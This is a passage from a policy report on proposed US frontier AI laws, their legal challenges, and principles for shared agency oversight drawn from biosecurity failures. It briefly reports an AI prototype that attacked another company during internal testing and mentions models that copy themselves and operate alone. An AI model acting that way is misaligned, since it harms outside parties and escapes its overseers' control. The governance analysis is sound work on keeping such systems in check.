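The other common complaint is about trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* covered industry concerns that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could endanger them. FRONTIER lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, while IVOs see everything. This seems a fair compromise for the public reports, but it gives more people access to valuable secrets, and an evaluator who had worked inside two rival companies would be a tempting target for spies.

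State law has caused the sharpest disagreement, and Congress has changed direction on it quickly. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have warned that a patchwork of state AI laws burdens developers, who may have to satisfy several versions of the same duty. In response, the June draft would override state laws on model development for three years. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argued for fixing the bill.

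The July text had a narrower override, aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 but not at general laws like the ones Bonta has used against OpenAI. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The objection that state laws create a patchwork has some merit when it comes to paperwork, because filing three slightly different incident forms adds work without any benefit. So far it is weaker for the substance of the rules, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the companies their laws cover are some of the richest in the world. A federal floor could also reduce duplicate paperwork if states accepted a federal report in place of their own.

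### Constitutional challenges

A company that dislikes one of these laws would probably challenge it in court. It would have difficulty disputing Congress's power to regulate the industry, since frontier models are sold across state lines, but it would have a stronger case against particular methods of regulation.

A licensing rule might violate the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. A developer could argue that publishing model weights is like publishing encryption code. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model does, not any idea it expresses. Courts have not settled the question. MONITOR would be more open to a First Amendment challenge than FRONTIER because it would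 require permission in advance for every covered release. A rule against using a dangerous model inside a company involves much less speech, so it should be easier to defend.

Placing evaluators inside companies raises a Fourth Amendment question about searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral official before complying. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, but AI has no comparable history of regulation. SAFE could address this by letting companies contest a demand for access before facing a penalty.

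Trade secrets count as property, so a company might also demand compensation if the government revealed them. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no such claim over data it submitted knowing how the government might use it. A clear new statute would therefore be legally safer than an official's improvised use of an old one.

Critics could also object that IVOs are private bodies with public power. This is a weak objection to FRONTIER, because it lets an IVO only report and refer, and leaves the decision to halt a model to the commerce secretary. None of these challenges looks likely to defeat all three bills, but they could delay enforcement for a year or more if a judge suspended a rule during the case.

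### What has moved in Congress

Very little of this has come close to passing. On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

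The July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add language on keeping models contained and pushed for a committee session in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

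Other members of Congress have proposed different regulators. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

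These bills conflict as written. FRONTIER would make the commerce secretary the only official who can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, while the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security an emergency power. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a developer might not know which department it had to obey in an emergency.

In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Their bill, Sanders's bill and a separate kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy had no timetable for a vote that month, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

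This Congress ends in early January, so the November and December proposals are mostly a starting point for the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help bills sponsored mainly by Democrats get hearings and votes. But those bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three main proposals.

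## Design principles for AI oversight shared among agencies

The bills before Congress would put different departments in charge of dangerous AI models, but several agencies would share the work whichever bill passed. This is normal, since the average federal law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give several reasons for the overlap. Congressional committees want a role for the agencies they supervise. Lawmakers who disagree about a goal sometimes compromise by empowering two agencies with different priorities, and some members want more than one kind of expertise. Other overlaps are accidental, because each Congress adds duties without knowing how they will interact with existing ones.

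The failures in biology oversight suggest eight principles for sharing authority over AI. Some fit AI better than they fit biology, and all have drawbacks.

### A law that covers the activity, whoever pays

No American official had to review the horsepox project, because a private company paid for it and a Canadian laboratory did the work. An AI law modeled on the select agent rules would impose the same duties on anyone who trains or runs a sufficiently dangerous model, whether a startup, a university or a defense contractor.

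The rules would also cover the federal government. Agencies buy AI models and may commission their own, and a model's danger doesn't depend on who paid for it. Agencies could report classified models through secure channels, but exempting them would again make oversight depend on the source of funding, as in dual-use biology, where federal rules have largely missed privately funded research.

Breaching these duties must also have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give force to the other obligations in one proposed framework, but that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard.

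An American law would have limited reach abroad, where someone could still train a dangerous model or modify one with freely available weights. Opponents can therefore argue that the law would burden the most cooperative developers and miss the rest. This is a good argument against regulating everyone who uses AI, but a weaker one against a narrow law for the most capable models. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, expect the most powerful new abilities to appear in those models first, and an early warning would give everyone else time to prepare.

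### Coverage decisions by someone with no stake in the answer

NIAID decided for itself whether the EcoHealth grant needed outside review. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to let the developer, or an agency that promotes the industry, decide whether a system needs outside review.

Nuclear power shows why separating promotion from regulation within one agency may not be enough. A 1954 law had the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promote nuclear power and license reactors. Gross (1976) explains in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that the regulatory staff had no organizational connection to the research staff, but the same five commissioners controlled both. Citizens who objected at licensing hearings believed the staff had already decided, at least informally, to grant the permit, and refusals were rare.

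By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the NRC that year to take over regulation. Promotion went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

Like the AEC, the Commerce Department could end up regulating an industry it also promotes. It promotes American business, and its CAISI is already the AI industry's main contact for testing. The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary in charge of AI security, but that official would answer to the same commerce secretary. The NSA is further from the industry, though an intelligence agency may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A small independent office could make only the coverage decisions and leave the testing to CAISI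 and the NSA. Developers could still apply a computing threshold themselves, because the office could check their figures against computing suppliers' records.

Critics of the 1974 split have attacked it from both directions. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led people to ask whether the new regulator was strict enough, as in Time's *Does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate enough?* The pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights writes that many observers see the AEC's end as a major turning point in the growth of nuclear power. An agency that only regulates gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products, so it may become too cautious. This is a reason to give the independent AI office only the coverage decision. If that office were too cautious, a developer would face an unnecessary review but would not lose its product.

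### One lead agency, with written duties for the others

GAO spent more than a decade asking for a single entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories, and the White House never named one. For AI, one official should receive every report about a dangerous model and be accountable for what happens next. The law should also specify what other agencies must contribute and by when. For example, the NSA could test for hacking ability, the health department could assess biological risks, and CISA could warn the operators of vulnerable systems.

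Personal contacts are a poor substitute for written duties. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the CDC needed the FBI's help but had no established link with it. According to Perrow's *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006), a CDC official reached the right office only because she had befriended an FBI agent through an unrelated conference the year before.

Freeman and Rossi rank consultation provisions by how much they burden the deciding agency. The weakest allow it to consult other agencies. Stronger ones require it to consult them, to respond publicly to their advice, or to treat another agency's position as the default. The strongest require every agency to agree.

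Requiring every agency to agree would give each one a veto. A power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from several agencies, and any one of them can block it. For AI, it seems better to require the lead agency to answer other agencies' objections in writing. If the health department warned that a model could help someone make a virus, the lead agency could overrule the department but would have to explain why, in a classified document if necessary. Congress or a court could read the explanation later.

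Agencies could start coordinating oversight without a new law. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended interagency agreements and joint rules. CAISI and the NSA, for example, could agree on who tells whom about a dangerous model.

The White House could lead instead, as it is trying to do with the SI Force. After the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush set up a White House homeland security office under Tom Ridge, with about 50 professionals. According to the Wilson Center, the administration argued that Ridge had enough authority because he met the president at least three times a day. Perrow considers this office in many respects the most promising option at the time, because it could move quickly and coordinate agencies without merging them. But it depended on strong support from the president, and Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with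 the chief of staff. An AI coordinator without legal powers could lose influence just as quickly.

Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that putting coordination into law can blur accountability within the executive branch and make agencies more independent of the president. Congress could address much of this concern by naming one lead official whom the president can fire. But the president could then fire that official for stopping a favored company's model, so Congress would have to choose between keeping the official accountable to the president and protecting the official from being fired for such decisions.

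### Why not merge the agencies?

The Department of Homeland Security's history is a reason to give AI oversight to a lead agency with several partners, even though a single department might seem simpler. Congress created the department in 2002 by combining 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees and 650 separate computer systems. Perrow writes that dozens of congressional committees still claimed authority to oversee it, and that Secretary Ridge and his top assistants testified 160 times in the first year. GAO's *DHS Management* explains that auditors listed the merger as high-risk in 2003 because several of the 22 agencies already had major management problems. In 2025 GAO still considered the department's computer and financial systems high-risk.

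The merged agencies' older work suffered too. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that the president gave the agencies new security duties without additional budgets, forcing them to move resources away from their existing duties. They conclude that this apparently came at the expense of homeland security itself. Cuéllar writes in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that the Coast Guard, which also enforces environmental and safety rules, faced constraints on its regulatory work. Some legislators had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

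An AI department would risk similar losses. The NSA's evaluators are useful partly because they work beside people who track foreign hackers, and moving the evaluators to a new department would weaken that connection. A department created in 2027 also might not function well until the early 2030s. Perrow cites research that corporate mergers take five to seven years to work, and he expects government mergers to be harder. Freeman and Rossi add that a merger can turn a coordination problem between agencies into one inside a single agency, where it may be harder for outsiders to see.

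They also find that agencies and committees rarely give up authority once they have it. This is a good reason to choose a lead agency for AI soon, while most federal arrangements are new and voluntary.

### When overlap is useful

In a 1969 paper, the political scientist Martin Landau defended the kind of seemingly wasteful duplication that occurs when two agencies test the same model. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes his argument, which drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, that enough unreliable parts can form a reliable system. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his view that an organization with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

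Suppose each evaluator misses a dangerous capability one time in five. If two evaluators work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With three, it is 0.8 percent.

Evaluators are rarely that independent. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that more security forces at nuclear sites may produce less security. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists Sagan's reasons, starting with "common-mode" problems, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In AI, a developer might give CAISI and the NSA the same faulty version of a model. If that happened one time in ten and hid the danger completely, the chance that both would miss it would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6 percent. Adding more evaluators of the same version could not bring it below 10 percent. A second evaluator is therefore much more useful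 if it has its own access to the model and its own tests.

When Congress gives two agencies the same duty, each may also assume that the other is doing the job. Freeman and Rossi cite an argument that this is the most common result. Companies also have to pay for the duplication. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, makes this complaint about a patchwork of state rules, and a developer answering to five federal agencies could make it too.

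Overlap among agencies is more useful for finding dangers than for deciding how to respond to them. Two agencies could test a model, one official could make the decision, and the developer could file a single report for all of them to use.

### Triggers based on capability, not only lists

The 2012 list of pathogens missed coronaviruses, and President Trump's June order has a similar gap because it covers only hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues would also include a model's ability to help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, to manipulate people, and to copy itself and operate alone. They also suggest reporting a model's tendency to cause extreme harm.

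Capability triggers are hard to apply because nobody can measure what a model can do before building it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed for some time. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently pointed out that the definitions are also vague. A company that is unsure what to report might send officials everything to avoid liability, or very little if it fears the law won't protect it.

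Lists and computing thresholds are much easier to apply than tests of a model's capabilities, so a good rule would use both methods. A model trained with computing above a threshold would have to undergo a set of tests, and the results would determine whether it needed a full review. The regulator should be able to add tests and lower the threshold without waiting for Congress.

### Review before the dangerous step

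The NSABB saw the bird flu papers only after the experiments were over. A review just before an AI model's public release could also come too late, since OpenAI's prototype attacked another company during internal testing. Reviewers should therefore look at a developer's plans before a very large training run, and again before the developer uses the finished model widely inside its own systems. The first review could cover only security and containment, because nobody would yet know what the model could do. A third review, before release, could focus on misuse by customers.

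Developers will object to the delay, and the nuclear record partly supports them. The AEC's review before a construction permit took about a year, and an AI model might be obsolete after a wait that long. But legal challenges caused little delay, according to a survey Gross cites of 28 nuclear plants due to start operating in 1973. They caused nine months of delay across all 28, or about 10 days per plant, while poor labor productivity caused 84 months.

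Reviewers could save time by working alongside the developer during training and testing, as the SAFE draft proposes. But they might come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. Moving reviewers between companies every few months might help, although they would then know several rivals' secrets.

### A power to halt, with exit conditions set in advance

No official had a duty to end the 2014 funding pause. An order halting an AI model should specify what must stop, such as its release, its use inside the company or only its internet access, and what evidence would end the halt. For example, the lead agency might lift an order once outside testers had spent 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and failed. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to include such conditions. Publishing standard conditions beforehand would be better still, because developers could prepare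 to meet them.

An official with the power to halt a company's main product could threaten to use it to punish the company for its politics or to help a competitor. Workplace safety law partly guards against this kind of abuse. One agency writes and enforces the rules, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Freeman and Rossi describe this separation as desirable because it helps keep the judging impartial. An AI developer could have a similar right to appeal within days to a body outside the lead agency.

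The threat of a halt could also discourage honesty. If a company reports a dangerous capability and loses its launch date as a result, other companies may decide to test less. Congress could exempt companies that report promptly from fines and punish those that skip required tests. These measures would not remove the problem, because a halt would still cost the reporting company money.

### Published decisions and counts

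NIAID never published a list of the proposals it considered sending to the P3CO panel but didn't. An AI regulator should publish how many models developers report, how many it tests, how many it halts, and how often it misses a deadline. The most useful figure would be the number of models it decides not to cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that companies should publish safety frameworks, but these frameworks describe companies' plans and don't show what officials decided.

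The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than it was for the P3CO panel. O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders have time to prepare for a dangerous capability only while attackers do not know about it or cannot get access to it. There are also only about five frontier developers, so publishing just the number of models that failed a test could identify one of them. If the regulator announced that one model had failed a biology test, and only one company was preparing a launch, everyone would know which company it was.

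According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), international security agreements also have to balance transparency against security. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to wait six months before publishing most details, but give congressional committees and GAO immediate access.

### Deadlines with a default outcome

The White House missed its own deadline for the 2026 biology policy, and research stayed suspended in the meantime. Deadlines like this have little effect unless missing them triggers some consequence.

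Either default for a missed review deadline has problems. Suppose developers submit 12 models in a year and the agency has enough staff to review eight. If a model may go ahead once the deadline passes, four will go ahead without review. If it has to wait, four will still be waiting at the end of the year, and an official could block a product by doing nothing.

The default could depend on the results of the first tests. A model with no serious warning signs could go ahead when the deadline passed. A model that had crossed a danger threshold would have to wait, and the decision would automatically move to the head of the lead agency. The agency head would then have a week to sign an approval or a halt. An agency head with little evidence might order a halt, but the developer would at least have a signed decision to appeal.

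Congress could also set a default for late regulations by writing a simple standard into the law that would apply until the agency finished its own.

### Where AI differs from pathogen research

The table shows how six differences between the fields affect these principles.

| Difference | Principle it strengthens | Principle it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies build frontier models | One lead agency, which can know every developer | Published counts, which may identify a company |
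| Training needs a lot of computing, which others can see | Early review, since officials can learn of large projects in advance | None now, but computing thresholds will become less useful as training gets cheaper |
| Private money pays for most of the work | A law that covers everyone, since there is no grant to withhold | The power to halt, since companies can afford long court fights |
| Anyone with the files can copy a model | Review before release, and better protection against theft | The power to halt, since no order can recall every copy |
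| Models change within months | Capability triggers and short deadlines | Written duties, which may go out of date |
| Agencies are also customers | Independent coverage decisions | One lead agency, since few candidates are neutral |

Computing is the biggest practical advantage that AI oversight has over oversight of biology. A frontier training run needs a great deal of electricity and many chips, while altering a virus does not. This advantage may not last for any given capability, because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, better methods and cheaper hardware steadily reduce the cost of matching earlier frontier models. Computing records could therefore help officials find the first company to reach a dangerous capability, but probably not companies that reach it much later.

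Early review matters even more for AI than for biology because models can be copied. Neither an escaped virus nor a leaked model can be recalled. A laboratory can destroy its samples before anything escapes, but a developer may not notice that a model has been stolen, because the thief leaves the original in place.

The comparison between AI and dual-use biology is weakest on benefits. Experts still disagree about whether gain-of-function research has produced useful vaccines, but frontier models have uses throughout the economy. Some dangerous capabilities also help with defense. For example, a model that can find software flaws can help people fix them. Halting a model would therefore probably sacrifice more benefits than halting a virus experiment, and giving defenders early access to the model is sometimes the better response.

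A department that relied on a developer's model for its own work might hesitate to halt the model. But its contracts would also give it some influence over the developer, even without a new law.

### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model internally, and its safety team finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The model has not hurt anyone or deceived the company, and the company has not set a release date.

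As of early December 2026, no federal law clearly requires the company to tell anyone. A bill introduced in the House in June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but Congress has not passed it. CAISI might find out if it had an agreement with the company and the company offered the model for testing. The NSA would not cover the model under the June order because the danger does not involve hacking. If the company had kept its promises under the White House accord, an outside auditor might tell its board.

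California could be the first government to learn of the discovery. It would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, but the company might have to mention it in its next summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, which could be three months away. State officials could then pass the summary to federal officials.

Even if everyone knew, the company would still decide what to do with the model. CAISI could only warn. Commerce might require an export license for the weights, but that would not stop the company's American employees from using the model. Health officials could ask DNA suppliers to watch for suspicious orders. The FTC and state attorneys general could investigate if the company had misled people. None of these bodies clearly has the power to stop the model because of its capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues call part of this problem a "defense gap," meaning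 that no agency is clearly responsible for certain risks.

Under the eight principles, events might go as follows. The time limits are illustrations.

1. The company reports the test result to the lead agency within 24 hours. It has to do so regardless of who paid for the model or whether it plans a release.
2. The lead agency tells CAISI, the health department and a few other officials that day, and keeps the group small so that the information doesn't leak.
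3. An independent office decides within three days that the model needs a full review. Until the review ends, only the company's safety staff may use the model, and the company has to protect the weights more strictly.
4. Two teams test the model separately over the next two weeks. They compare its help with what a novice could get from textbooks and existing models, because only the difference is a new danger.
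5. Health officials meanwhile work with DNA suppliers on which orders to flag.
6. The lead agency decides by day 30. If it misses the deadline, its head has one more week to sign an approval or a halt, and any halt has to include the conditions for lifting it.
7. The next public report counts the case, and the details follow once they are no longer useful to an attacker.

The agencies might still disagree. If CAISI found little additional danger and the health department found a lot, the lead agency would have to choose between the two findings and explain its choice in writing. It could choose wrongly, but everyone would know which agency had made the decision.

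This procedure also depends on the company running the test and reporting the result honestly. Required tests and legal protection for employees would help. So would a way for outside researchers to report what they find, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up.

Other developers may be close to the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments order tests of models trained at a similar scale, which would not take long with about five frontier developers. But competitors would infer from a sudden request for one unusual test that somebody had found a new capability. The lead agency might do better to add the test quietly to those every developer already has to run.
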